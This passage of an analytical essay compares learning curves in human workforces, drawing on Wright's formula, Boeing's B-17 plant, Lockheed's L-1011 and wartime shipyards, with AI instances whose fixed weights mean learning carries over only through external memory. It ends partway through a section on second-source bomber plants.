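# Learning from experience in human workforces and in AI instances with fixed weights

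## What a learning curve measures, and what fixed weights leave out

A learning curve shows how the cost or time of a unit of work changes with the number of units already completed. Engineers first drew such curves for aircraft, and later studies found similar ones in shipbuilding, machine tools, specialty chemicals and semiconductors. The hours per unit fall quickly at first and then more slowly. Large language models, which write text and code, do not obviously follow the same pattern. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers in a neural network that are set during training and normally stay fixed after release. What does a workforce of AI instances (running copies of a model) lose if each instance starts every session from the same weights, while a human team improves with each job?

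### Wright's formula and the 80% curve

T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the formula behind most learning curves in 1936. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of Boeing's wartime bomber plant, recounts how Wright plotted cost against the sequence number of the airplane. The points made a falling curve, which became a straight line on logarithmic scales. A straight line on those scales means a power law:

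cost of unit x = a·x^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first unit, x is the unit's place in the sequence, and b sets how fast the cost falls. Doubling x always multiplies the cost by the same fraction, 2^(−b), called the progress ratio, because a·(2x)^(−b) = 2^(−b)·a·x^(−b). A ratio of 80% means that each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by a fifth. A lower ratio means faster improvement.

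For an 80% curve, b must satisfy 2^(−b) = 0.8, which gives b ≈ 0.322. If the first unit takes 1,000 hours, the rest follow:

| Unit | Hours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 800 |
| 4 | 640 |
| 8 | 512 |
| 100 | about 227 |
| 200 | about 182 |

The second unit takes 200 fewer hours than the first, while the two-hundredth takes only 45 fewer than the hundredth. The total saving is still large, because the first hundred units take about 32,650 hours, whereas a team that never improved on its first attempt would need 100,000.

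The formula has two versions, which give different results from the same numbers. In *Cumulative Average Formulation*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, associates Wright with a cumulative average version, where the constant percentage applies to the average cost of all units so far. *Cost Estimating Using a New Learning Curve Theory for Non-Constant Production Rates* (2020) credits the version for individual units to J. R. Crawford, who formulated it in 1947. On an 80% curve that starts at 1,000 hours, the average version gives an average of 800 hours for the first two units, so the second unit takes 600. The hundredth takes about 154. The history is less clear-cut than these attributions, since Mishina describes Wright as concerned with the cost of the Nth airplane. The table above and the calculations below use the unit version.

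The 80% figure comes from airframe work and does not carry over to every job. In *Profit from the Learning Curve* (1964), Hirschmann reported ratios of about 80% where three-quarters of the direct labour was hand assembly, about 85% where it was split evenly between assembly and machine work, and about 90% where three-quarters of it was machine-paced. In the example, the hundredth unit would still take 497 hours on a 90% curve.

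The ratio doesn't have to stay constant, either. *Cost Estimating Using a New Learning Curve Theory* compared the traditional curves with one whose learning rate diminishes as output grows, using production data on 169 items made for the US Department of Defense. The diminishing curve systematically reduced the error, but the results varied too much to establish the average reduction. In the 1960s, the Boston Consulting Group sold its clients an "experience curve" on which costs fell by 20–30% with every doubling, without limit. *Learning by Doing* (Thompson, 2010), a review of the economic literature, found little support for that. Productivity growth is bounded when it comes mainly from passive learning (improvement that is simply a by-product of production), and growth that continues generally has another cause.

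### What a falling curve can contain

The formula does not show who or what has improved. Wright's list of causes began with "the improvement in proficiency of a workman". He also cited fewer disruptive changes for workers, setup time for machines and fixtures spread over more airplanes, and better tooling and standard procedures that let the factory use less skilled labour. He did not call the result a learning curve. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, argues that this caution was justified, because only one of Wright's explanations is unambiguously organizational learning and the others fit ordinary economies of scale just as well.

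A falling curve can therefore combine three effects. The first is individual practice, as when a fitter who has wired fifty fuselages wires the next one faster. The second is change in the organization's routines, tools, layout and records. The third is everything that would have lowered costs without experience of this particular job, such as new capital, larger scale or better outside technology.

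Individual practice and organizational change are hard to tell apart because both grow with output. Mishina describes two interpretations of the learning curve, in which cumulative output measures either how much practice the direct workers have had or how much feedback the engineers have received from the shop floor. In the second, the work gets easier for a person of unchanged skill because the engineers have refined the product and the process. Hirschmann's evidence from oil refining shows how far improvement can go with few workers involved. After some years, refineries ran their catalytic cracking units, which break heavy oil into lighter products, well above design capacity because staff had found and removed one bottleneck after another. Much of that gain came from changes to the equipment and the way the refinery ran it, so a new operator could benefit from it on the first day.

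The distinction matters when people leave, because a fitter's dexterity goes with the fitter, while a jig or a written procedure stays. Argote (1996), in *Organizational learning curves*, analyses how far the gains reside in individual workers, in the organization's structure or in its technology.

Another difficulty is that statistics often cannot separate the effect of experience from the effect of scale, because cumulative output is only the rate of output added up over time, and in most of the data both rise together. Mishina points out that the causes Adam Smith gave for the output of a pin factory match Wright's almost perfectly: the dexterity of each worker, the time saved by not switching between tasks, and the invention of machines. Yet Smith was writing about the division of labour in a large operation, while Wright was writing about the number of airplanes built.

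GAO, in *Production Rate Effects and Breaks in Production*, gives a formula that tries to separate them by adding the production rate Q. With the signs used above it reads:

cost of unit x = a·x^(−b)·Q^(−r)

In this version, b measures the effect of experience and r measures the effect of the production rate. If output has grown by a steady percentage every month for a long time, cumulative output Q is proportional to the current rate x, and the cost becomes a constant times x^(−(b+r)). The data then determine only the sum of b and r. An apparent 80% curve, with an exponent of 0.322, could be all experience, all scale, or any split between the two. To separate them, an analyst needs a period in which the rate and the running total moved differently, or detailed evidence from inside the factory.

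Data on production for the Second World War come closer to meeting that condition than most, because military demand came largely from outside the firms. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) attribute the fall in wartime costs to growing experience and outside technological progress in roughly similar proportions. A progress ratio from a raw plot of cost against output may therefore considerably overstate how much experience lowered costs.

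### Weights, context and external memory

The question of where learning is stored also applies to AI systems, whose parts are easier to name. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers, describes a neural network as a mass of connected units in which each connection has a numerical weight. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network produces useful output. Once a developer releases a leading model, its weights stay frozen, so a user who tells the model it did a good job does not change them. One reason developers freeze them is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites earlier abilities.

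The context is the text a model can read during a session: its instructions, the documents supplied, the conversation so far and the results of any tools it has used. A model can improve within a session from this text alone. If a user corrects the format of the first report, the model will probably get the second one right. The improvement lasts only while the correction remains in the context, and in a new session without it the model starts by making the old mistake again. Some models can take in a million tokens or more at once (a token is a word or a piece of one), which allows longer sessions but does not make the improvement permanent.

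External memory is the notes, rules, code or records kept outside the weights for later sessions to use. Transformer gives the example of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which can seem to remember a user. The software keeps information from earlier chats in a separate database, and the model reads it much as it would an attached file. The harness, the software around the model, stores and retrieves this information. It also gives the model its tools and manages what goes into the context.

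An agent, a model that carries out tasks by using tools, might send a company's booking system a request with the date in the wrong format. The system returns an error, the agent tries another format, and the booking goes through. The error and the fix stay in the context for the rest of the session. If the harness saves a one-line rule about dates and loads it next time, a later instance can get the format right on its first attempt. Otherwise, it has to run into the same error.

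A group calling itself the CLE Team puts this into one equation in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which presents a test of whether AI agents improve through a series of professional assignments. Let θ stand for the weights and s for the state kept outside them, such as memories and reusable procedures. Experience e includes records of what the agent did, what came back, and any feedback. An update rule U turns the old pair into a new one:

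(θ, s) → (θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Retraining changes θ, and writing a note changes s. With fixed weights, the rule becomes (θ, s) → (θ, s′), so one session can affect the next only through s. If s does not change either, the next session starts exactly where the last one did, no matter how much the agent worked out in between.

Sources disagree on whether a change in s alone counts as learning. Transformer uses the word only for changes to the weights, and compares a model with a memory database to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and checks his notes instead. The CLE Team counts both kinds of change as continual learning, provided that they improve later work and preserve useful earlier abilities. The broader usage is more practical here, since a factory's new jig or revised manual would normally count as part of its learning. It does not settle how much of a skill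 fits into notes. Notes can hold a rule about date formats, but perhaps not an experienced fitter's judgement, and even a useful note only helps if the harness brings it up at the right moment.

Individual practice contributes to the human learning curve by lastingly changing the worker. Fixed weights rule out the nearest equivalent in an AI instance, and whatever it learns in its context lasts only as long as the session. Routines, tools and records can still accumulate if the harness or the people running it keep them. Causes other than experience can also lower the cost per job, such as a developer releasing a better model or a customer buying more computing power, even though no instance has carried anything over from an earlier job.

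### Starting level and rate of improvement

Wright's formula has one parameter for where a worker starts and another for how fast the worker improves, and the two can vary independently. Hirschmann found that the cost of the first unit varied greatly between products, because some are far more complex, while the rate of improvement was much the same across similar kinds of work. Training gives an AI model a great deal of general knowledge before its first job, so that job may well cost little, but this has no bearing on whether its hundredth job will cost less.

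Suppose an AI instance does every job at a cost equal to 400 hours of human work, while a human team takes 1,000 hours for its first job and follows an 80% curve. The team first becomes cheaper per job on the eighteenth, which takes it about 394 hours, but its total cost stays higher than the AI's until about the fiftieth. The AI is therefore cheaper for a customer with ten jobs, and the team is cheaper for one with five hundred, as long as the jobs are similar enough for experience to carry over and the team stays together.

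Most tests of AI agents measure only the starting level. They present and score each task separately, and the CLE Team objects that such scores describe performance without showing whether it improves. Some memory tests check whether an agent can answer questions about its earlier interactions, not whether those interactions help it do the next task better. Files that persist between sessions do not prove that an agent has improved either. Measuring the rate of improvement requires a sequence of related tasks in which earlier experience could help, and a comparison with the same system working without that experience.

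The curve's meaning also depends on whose units x counts. In a factory, x is usually the output of the whole plant, so the formula pools the experience of every worker. If a hundred AI instances with fixed weights and no shared external memory each do one job at the same time, they complete a hundred jobs in total, but each instance is doing its first. A plot of cost per job against total jobs would be flat, even after ten thousand jobs.

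## Aircraft factories in the Second World War

Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle built almost all of the company's B-17 Flying Fortress heavy bombers. During the mass-production years it made essentially one product for one customer, the US government, which kept detailed records of the hours worked. The people on the shop floor changed so much that the plant's experience grew far faster than its typical worker's. Mishina used the records to work out who or what had improved.

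### The B-17 curve

The five B-17 bombers that Boeing delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each, or about 71 years of work for one person. Direct labour covers the people who make and assemble the airplane, including those at subcontractors, but not managers and planners. By August 1944 the average had fallen to 15,316 hours, a drop of 89% in 35 months. Monthly deliveries rose from 5 to a peak of 362 in March 1944. Boeing then began converting the plant to the newer B-29, and the hours per B-17 rose to 21,357 by December.

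Mishina found that over these 40 months, hours fell by 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative output, a progress ratio of about 72%. The price the government paid fell much less than hours did overall, by about 40% to roughly $145,000 at the end of the B-17G run, because labour was only part of the cost of an airplane.

The 72% figure has two problems. The count starts with the B-17E and leaves out 134 earlier B-17s, so going from 5 airplanes to 10 counts as a full doubling. Including the earlier airplanes would make the same step 139 to 144, an increase of less than 4%. The fitted curve also differed systematically from the actual hours throughout 1944. It depends only on cumulative output, which can only grow, so it cannot turn upwards as the hours did at the end of that year.

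### What changed inside the plant

The employment records suggest that workers getting faster through practice, the most obvious explanation for the fall, accounts for little of it. Boeing's direct workforce grew from 9,972 to 21,083 in the six months after August 1941, then hovered around 17,000. Many of the skilled men who had built the early B-17s enlisted or became supervisors, and Boeing lowered its hiring standards to replace them. It employed fewer than 1,000 women in 1941 and 16,000 by early 1944. When the plant was at its most productive, most of these women had held a factory job for only a year or two.

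Mishina does not deny that individuals learned. In 1944 the company adopted 2,380 of the 12,493 suggestions its employees sent in. He argues that a workforce with such high turnover could not accumulate much skill, and that a ninefold improvement is too large for skill to explain anyway. This is convincing for craft skills that take years to acquire, but less so for narrow, repetitive tasks that a new worker might master in a few months.

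Redesigned tooling explains more, especially at the start. The B-17E made about three-quarters of the existing tools obsolete. Boeing set up a Tooling Department in August 1940 and had most of the 70,000 dies and jigs (frames that hold parts in position) ready when mass production began. In a comment printed with Mishina's study, the economist Ross Thomson notes that productivity grew by about 14% a month until mid-1942 and by about 4% a month after that. He attributes much of the early growth to new equipment and mass-production methods, and probably to economies of scale. Equipment is a weaker explanation for the later growth, because Boeing had made 96% of its wartime investment in the plant by the end of 1942 and the hours kept falling for another twenty months.

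Better tools saved time mainly by producing parts that fit. Assembly took about 80% of the direct hours, and a substantial part of that was rework on parts that did not fit. The plant's tooling superintendent described a worker who used a hand tool to stay on schedule when the regular equipment broke down, which caused problems for the people who later had to fit the parts. Boeing reduced such errors with templates, production illustrations and revised procedures.

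Boeing next turned to subassembly, dividing the B-17E's airframe into roughly fifty large pieces. Each piece stayed in its jig while crews moved from piece to piece. An overhead crane then carried it to the section where workers would join it to others. As the production schedule rose, Boeing split the work into more and smaller sections, so more people could work on the same airplane at once without getting in each other's way.

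This made scheduling harder, because a large piece such as a forward fuselage could not leave its section until the next one had a free jig. A delay in one section quickly held up the others. When the system worked, though, each airplane spent much less time in the building: 1.48 months on average in late 1942, 0.88 months in 1943 and 0.48 months in 1944. The benefit follows from a simple relationship:

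airplanes in progress = months each airplane spends in the plant × airplanes finished per month

At 200 airplanes a month, the factory floor holds 296 unfinished airplanes if each stays 1.48 months, and 96 if each stays 0.48 months. Boeing had equipped the plant for 75 a month and had little floor space left, so it could reach 362 a month only by moving each airplane through faster.

Mishina infers that most of the hours saved had previously been spent on waiting, handling and other unproductive work. Part of his evidence comes from executives at other heavy-bomber makers, who found that handling took up more than 70% of the time a part spent in their plants and that some parts travelled over a mile between stations fifty feet apart.

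Engineering changes mostly made the B-17 harder to build. Boeing made 155 changes to the B-17E, 760 to the B-17F and 634 to the B-17G. Few were meant to make the airplane easier to build. Most answered requests from the battlefield, and the added guns and armour complicated assembly. Boeing coped by introducing the changes in blocks, so that all the airplanes in a batch followed the same design.

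Managing the supply of parts required more staff. The purchasing department grew from 6 to 130 people as it began to track every outside part and check suppliers' work on site. Production planning and control grew from 200 people in January 1939 to 2,960 in January 1945, although the later figure includes people working on the B-29. The direct hours exclude all of these employees' time. Part of the improvement came from hiring planners, so the B-17 curve overstates the saving in total labour.

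In Mishina's view, these planners and managers were the main learners, and they learned how to keep parts and airplanes moving through a crowded building. The plant thus kept improving for years while its direct workers came and went. In that respect it resembles a workforce of AI instances with fixed weights more than most factories do, although Boeing's planners could learn on the job.

The Ford Motor Company tried to build the know-how into its equipment instead. Its Willow Run plant in Michigan used heavy permanent tools and a long assembly line to make the B-24, a bomber of similar size. Production was highly efficient once it ran properly, but Ford took so long to sort out the details that the war ended before the plant reached peak capacity.

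### Repetition against new demands

Mishina also tested his account with regressions that compared three measures of experience: months elapsed, cumulative output, and the highest monthly output the plant had reached so far. The third measure rises only when the plant produces more in a month than it ever has before. Each regression also controlled for the current rate of output and capital per worker.

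The highest output so far explained the hours best, and only this measure left no clear pattern in the errors. When he included it together with cumulative output, the coefficient on cumulative output shrank to −0.052 (standard error 0.065), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient on the highest output was −0.444. He concluded that the plant learned only when it raised output above the highest level it had already reached.

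The evidence for this is weaker than the coefficients suggest. While production was expanding, the highest output so far was nearly always the current output, and the two had a correlation of 0.996 over the first 31 months. The test therefore depends on the last nine months, when the plant was switching to the B-29. Mishina acknowledges that the disruption could have hidden some continued learning. Thomson asks whether the causation runs the other way, since a plant that has learned to work more efficiently will set new output records as a result.

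### Separating experience from time

Data from one plant cannot show how much its costs would have fallen without experience, so Lafond and colleagues compared hundreds of wartime products. In peacetime, lower costs lead to lower prices, more sales and therefore more experience, and an analyst can easily mistake this for experience lowering costs. Wartime orders depended mainly on military needs, and because output rose and fell sharply, cumulative production did not simply rise steadily over time.

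They assembled three datasets. The first has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit: 124 for aircraft, 5 for ships and 23 from Ford's archives, mostly for motor vehicles. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third consists of price indices for War Department contracts. Their main model, leaving out a term for current output that turned out to matter little, is:

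change in log cost = α + β × change in log experience

Here experience is cumulative output. The constant α captures the fall in cost that comes with each month regardless of how much a producer has made, and β captures the effect of experience. The estimates in their 2020 working paper are:

| Data | Average fall per month | Fall per doubling of experience | Share of the fall due to experience |
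|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 14% | about 67% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 4% | about 40% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | about 46% |

The third column is calculated from β, and the last column shows what remains after removing the part that comes with time. The 2022 article by Lafond and colleagues still reports the roughly even split.

In the labour data, a conventional regression on experience alone gave a 20% fall for each doubling of experience, the same as Wright's curve. An 80% ratio can therefore appear even when a third of the improvement would have happened without the added experience.

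The split is approximate and depends on assumptions about how much producers had made before the war. Lafond and colleagues put the plausible maximum for time's share at about 70%. When they let each category of contract have its own time trend, the estimated effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out the original estimate. Results also varied greatly between products.

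"Experience" is also broad here, covering anything that grew with a product's cumulative output, including research and better management. The data did not include monthly figures for research on each product. The time trend is just as broad and would include anything one producer learned from another. The results separate productivity changes associated with making more of a product from other changes, but they do not show whether workers, managers or engineers did the learning.

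### Plants with little spare capacity

Officials chose which plants would build bombers and preferred those that could deliver, though the war may have determined how many bombers the government wanted. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) shows how much this selection matters, using monthly reports by American airframe makers. The reports cover 61 plants and 83 models in 204 combinations, which the study calls production lines. Lines with a large cumulative output by May 1945 had tended to be more productive 16 months earlier. A conventional learning curve would attribute part of that head start to experience.

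To get around the problem, Ilzetzki predicted demand for each line's aircraft from the output of all the other lines making the same broad type, such as bombers, fighters or transports. Military strategy largely decided the balance between types. Demand for fighters rose in 1943, for example, when it became clear that bombers and transports needed escorts. The efficiency of any one fighter plant had little to do with that decision, so the resulting change in the plant's orders was close to a shock from outside the plant.

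A 1% increase in demand raised a production line's output per hour by about a third of 1% within a year. Output relative to labour and capital combined rose by a similar amount. Ilzetzki measured capital by the floor space in use, and accounting for spending on equipment barely changed the result. Bigger and better-equipped factories therefore do not explain the rise in output per hour.

The gain in productivity was larger in plants with little spare capacity. Ilzetzki measured capacity use by dividing the hours each plant worked by the hours it would have worked if it had run around the clock with every shift staffed as fully as its busiest one. The median plant reached 52% in late 1942, compared with a more usual 35% or so before and after the war. Plants that started above the median on this measure had a 60% larger gain in output per hour from the same increase in demand, and twice the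 gain in output relative to labour and capital combined. A plant that is already stretched has more reason to change how it works, because it has fewer idle shifts to fill when a new order arrives.

Aircraft plants made changes similar to those at Boeing. Ilzetzki and a research team searched newspapers and company reports for the first mention of each new production technique at each plant. By the end of the war, nearly half the plants had adopted some mass-production method. Larger past output was associated with more adoption only among plants that had started with high utilisation. The share of hours that the median plant outsourced to feeder plants, which built parts of the airframe, rose from 10% to 30%. Higher demand increased absence and resignations less in plants with long working weeks, possibly because managers at those plants had worked harder to keep people.

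High utilisation was not randomly assigned, however, and the busiest plants tended to be older. Ilzetzki still found the difference after allowing for age, but that check is weak in the online appendix to the journal version, *Learning by Necessity* (2024). The usual test of how well the other lines' output predicts a line's own demand gives a value of 3 there, and economists commonly regard anything below about 10 as a warning. The main regressions for the average plant give values of 24 and 30.

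Cumulative experience may still have mattered. Its effect faded quickly once Ilzetzki allowed for current production, but experience and current production move so closely together that the data cannot separate their effects well. The method also compares production lines with one another in the same month, which removes any improvement they all shared. The study can therefore show that demand raised productivity, but not how much of the industry's total gain came from demand.

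### German contracts and American shipyards

American aircraft makers mostly worked under contracts that reimbursed their costs and added a fixed fee, so they gained little directly by saving labour. Under a fixed-price contract, a firm keeps what it saves, which gives it a reason to use its experience to lower costs. Budrass, Scherner and Streb (2010) attribute the continuous growth of output and labour productivity in the German aircraft industry during the war to fixed-price contracts, learning and outsourcing.

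Outsourcing complicates comparisons of labour productivity because a firm that buys more finished parts needs fewer hours of its own labour per airplane, even if nobody has become faster. The American aircraft figures largely avoid this problem because they include hours worked outside the main plant.

Capital can cause a similar error. If a yard adds cranes and welding equipment while it builds its first ships, a regression that omits the equipment will attribute its effect to the number of ships already built. The best-known example is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel that American yards built in large numbers. In 1965 Rapping used the yards' records to argue that learning had produced much of their gain in productivity. Thompson returned to the case in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001) with better data on capital. Lafond and colleagues summarise his result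 as showing that earlier work had greatly overestimated learning by doing, and that labour productivity had risen mostly because the yards had more capital. Ilzetzki puts it a little more cautiously, saying that capital explains a large part of the growth.

The same correction for capital would probably be smaller for aircraft. Boeing's hours kept falling long after its main investments, and Ilzetzki's estimates still hold after accounting for equipment. But Lafond and colleagues did not adjust the 152 labour series they used for equipment, and they suggest that growing capital may be one reason labour hours fell so much faster than total costs.

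### How much of the fall to credit to experience

Lafond and colleagues provide the best available average for labour hours, estimating mainly from aircraft that experience accounted for two-thirds of the fall. This may be too high, because their measure of experience can also pick up the effects of new capital and of the government's preference for plants that were already efficient. It could also be too low, because the estimate attributes anything plants learned from each other to the passage of time. For total costs across a wider range of weapons, experience accounted for between 40% and 46% of the fall.

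No one has divided the fall in hours this way for the B-17 alone, but the average gives a rough idea. If experience accounted for two-thirds of the fall on a logarithmic scale, it would have cut the hours per airplane from about 143,000 to about 32,000, and other causes would have cut them further to 15,000. In Mishina's model, the rise in the highest output so far would by itself have cut the hours by 77.5%, also to about 32,000, and he attributes most of the remaining fall to the larger scale of production. The agreement is partly luck, because Mishina counts only new experience, while Lafond and colleagues count every unit.

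The studies disagree most about whether plants keep improving when production falls. The plant Mishina studied stopped improving when production shrank, and he rejects cumulative output as the cause of its earlier gains. Lafond and colleagues report that this pattern does not hold across their data. For example, monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at about 400 in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the hours per car kept falling fairly steadily. Ilzetzki's results are closer to Mishina's, since the largest gains came in plants under pressure, but they concern the effect of extra orders and do not show that learning stops when orders fall.

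None of these studies measured how much faster an individual worker became at the same task. At Boeing, the high turnover and the large reductions in waiting and rework suggest that individual speed gains were a small part of the total improvement.

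## Where factories keep what they learn, and how they lose it

Much of what Boeing's bomber plant learned stayed there when its workers left, some of it in tools and written procedures and some in the heads of planners and managers. Only the part in tools and procedures could pass unchanged to a worker who cannot learn. We can judge how large that part is by looking at how well new people perform when they take over a process that others have improved, and at how much productivity a plant loses when experienced people leave.

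### A second shift at a car plant

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) examines the production records of one assembly plant belonging to a major car maker. The plant tracked defects at hundreds of individual steps along the line, such as fitting one part. Most learning-curve data give only the total hours per unit, but defect records can show which steps improved and on whose shift.

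Defects per car and labour hours per car both fell quickly. Defects dropped by well over half in about the first two months and then declined more slowly, as on other learning curves.

The plant began with one shift and added a second several weeks later on the same line and equipment. According to *Capitalisn't*, from Chicago Booth, where Syverson teaches, the new workers trained by watching the first shift for a week. They started at about the defect rate the first shift had reached by then. If the earlier improvement had been mostly personal skill, they should have started with a high rate and taken weeks to bring it down. The two shifts also tended to have trouble at the same processes, which suggests that many defects came from the process rather than the worker.

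Absenteeism provided a second test. If regular workers held most of the know-how, defects should jump when other people fill in for them. Defects rose only modestly on days with more absences.

Levitt and colleagues concluded that the workers were an important conduit for the knowledge but did not retain most of it. For example, if a worker reports that a clip keeps breaking and an engineer changes it, the new clip holds for everybody on both shifts, including people who never heard about the problem. The plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity worked in this general way.

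The conclusion is plausible for this plant, but the second shift is not a clean test of it. The newcomers could have learned a good deal from a week of watching, since copying a working method is much quicker than finding one. In that case, some of the knowledge was in people's heads and passed from one person to another. Engineers and managers who had been there from the start could also have passed on what they knew, as could first-shift workers when the shifts changed over. The absenteeism result has a similar limit. Experienced colleagues can cover for a few missing workers, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen if everyone left at once.

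Some of the early improvement also may not have come from building cars. Jovanovic (1995) points out that companies introducing a new product or process spend heavily to train the workforce, assign extra engineers and get newly installed equipment running, and that this has a lasting effect on productivity. A second shift that starts after this work benefits from it. That still supports the view that the plant held the knowledge, but it makes the improvement less of a free by-product of production.

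Car assembly is also well suited to storing knowledge outside workers, because it divides the job into short, repetitive tasks that many people can do. The results may be quite different where one person works on the same assembly for weeks.

### A stock of experience that decays

Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner, was this kind of product. Lockheed California built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Benkard analyses the direct labour hours the company spent on each of the first 238. The hours exclude large parts made by subcontractors, such as the wings, but the amount of subcontracting stayed the same throughout.

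Over the first 112 aircraft, labour hours per aircraft followed an ordinary learning curve, falling by about 30% with each doubling of cumulative output. The 112th, built in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Then the hours started to rise, which a curve based on cumulative output cannot explain.

Benkard's explanation is organizational forgetting, the loss of productivity when people leave, work stops or the product changes. He used an equation that Argote, Beckman and Epple had introduced in 1990 in their work on wartime shipyards. It replaces cumulative output with a stock of experience that loses a constant fraction of its value every month:

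E(t+1) = δE(t) + q(t)

Here E(t) is the stock at the start of month t, q(t) is the number of aircraft finished that month, and δ is the fraction of the old stock that survives. If δ is 1, nothing decays and the stock is just cumulative output, as in Wright's formula. If δ is below 1, an aircraft finished last month counts for more than one finished five years ago. Labour per aircraft then depends on the stock:

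labour per aircraft = A·E^(−0.63)

A is a constant, and 0.63 is Benkard's estimate of the learning exponent, which means that doubling the stock would cut labour by about 35%. He found only 30% with the ordinary curve, because the company was forgetting while it learned and that curve shows only the net effect.

He estimated δ at 0.96, with a standard error of 0.003. Without new production, the stock would shrink by 4% a month and by about 39% over a year, since 0.96¹² is about 0.61.

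A steady rate of output therefore stops bringing improvement after a while. The stock levels off when the month's production just replaces the month's loss, at q/(1 − δ), or 25 times monthly output. A plant that has made two aircraft a month for many years has a stock equal to 50 aircraft, however many hundreds it has built. The equation gives the following results for the year after a change in output:

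| Output over the next 12 months | Stock at the end | Labour per aircraft compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at two a month | 50 | No change |
| Falls to one a month | about 40 | about 15% more |
| Stops completely | about 31 | about 36% more when work resumes |

If output stayed at one a month, the stock would eventually settle at 25, and each aircraft would need about 55% more labour than before.

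Lockheed's output was far less steady than this, ranging from 4 to 42 aircraft a year as the airlines' fortunes changed and the very similar McDonnell Douglas DC-10 competed for the same orders. After the slump of the mid-1970s, the stock of experience had run down. It can keep falling even when production starts to recover, because it shrinks in any month when output is less than the amount that decays.

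With decay added, the model explained more than three-quarters of the variation that the ordinary curve had left unexplained. Benkard also tested other explanations. A strike at Lockheed in the last three months of 1977 is an unlikely cause of the later peak in labour, because production was already very low during the strike and the peak came at the 181st aircraft, which Lockheed completed in March 1980. If the company had kept idle workers on the payroll during the slump, hours per aircraft should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when it was high. Economies of scale do not fit either, because higher output went with less labour per aircraft in the early years but more in the later years.

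Lockheed's union contract probably made the forgetting worse. When a better job opened up, employees with enough seniority had a right to it, which left their old jobs open to others. In a layoff, senior workers could displace junior ones. One opening could cause as many as ten positions to change hands. Whenever employment changed, Lockheed therefore had to retrain many existing workers as well as train any new ones.

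Benkard believes that experience in aircraft production resides mainly in the workers, which is nearly the opposite of Mishina's view of Boeing. Boeing finished hundreds of bombers a month, so a new worker could repeat a task many times in a week. At Lockheed, which Benkard studied, workers spent as long as four weeks on an individual assembly and might not do the same job again for some time. Lockheed also made few changes to its process once production began, and industry executives told Benkard that even changes meant to improve efficiency could disrupt workers' routines and set productivity back. Practice probably mattered more at Lockheed, but the estimate of δ does not prove it, because the data don't record who left or what they knew. δ would fall in the same way if the plant lost planners, procedures fell out of use or workers forgot what they had learned.

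Wartime factories may have forgotten at a similar rate without anyone noticing. Benkard notes that if production is smooth, the same data could fit either a 20% learning rate with no forgetting or a 25% rate with 5% forgetting. The difference shows only when output falls sharply and then recovers.

### When the product changes

In 1978 Lockheed began making the L-1011-500 alongside the earlier models, in the same plants and on the same production line. The -500 had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different layout for the galley and cargo compartment. Benkard modeled a separate stock of experience for each type and estimated that building one aircraft of either type added about 0.70 of an aircraft's worth of experience to the other's stock. Building ten of the earlier aircraft therefore gave about as much useful experience for the -500 as building seven -500s.

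The first -500 therefore needed about 25% more labour than another aircraft of the old type would have, since 0.70^(−0.63) is 1.25. If Lockheed had kept making both types in equal numbers, each would have continued to need about 11% more labour than a single model made at the same total rate, because half the plant's work would always have been on the other type.

The 0.70 figure is less certain than the estimate of δ. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across versions of Benkard's model, and in one of them the margin of error was too wide to rule out complete transfer. The -500 also arrived around the time when forgetting was already raising the labour needed, so the effects of forgetting and incomplete transfer are hard to separate. A model that leaves out the transfer problem gives a lower δ of 0.952, which would leave about 55% of the stock after a year.

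Benkard used his estimates to calculate the effect of other production schedules. With one model and a steady 20 aircraft a year, the average L-1011 would have taken 373,700 hours to build. Building the same number at 40 a year would have cut the average by 13%, to 324,600 hours. The pace would make no difference on an ordinary learning curve, so the saving comes entirely from using experience before it decays.

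### What moved between shipyards

In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Argote, Beckman and Epple compared wartime American shipyards that all built Liberty ships. They found that experience decayed rapidly within a yard, much faster than Benkard later estimated for Lockheed. A yard's cumulative output therefore greatly overstated how much of that experience it still had.

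They also found some transfer between yards, but mainly when a yard began production. Later yards started out more productive than the early yards had. Once a yard was operating, it did not seem to gain from what other yards learned later. This would make sense if a new yard could adopt existing plans and methods when it opened, while later improvements mostly stayed in the yards that made them.

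Both results depend on how well the comparison accounts for equipment, which Thompson found to be a problem in earlier work on these yards. A yard that opened later may have had newer equipment, which would make it more productive at the start even if no experience was transferred. Similarly, anything that makes recent output a better guide to productivity than older output, such as new equipment or a change in the work, can look like forgetting in the estimate of decay.

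### What second bomber plants inherited

The US government had several companies build each of its heavy bombers, so the records show how new plants performed when an existing plant had already worked out how to make the airplane. Johnstone (2023), in *Second Source Manufacturing*, compared nine of these new plants with the plants that had started production first, which he calls the lead plants. He measured labour in hours per pound of aircraft and calculated what share of the lead plant's improvement was missing when the new plant built its first airplane:

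share of learning lost = (N − L) ÷ (F − L)

F is the labour for the lead plant's first airplane, L is the labour it needs by the time the new plant starts, and N is the labour for the new plant's first airplane. A share of 0% means that the new plant starts level with the lead plant, and 100% means that it starts where the lead plant had started, as if no learning had carried over.

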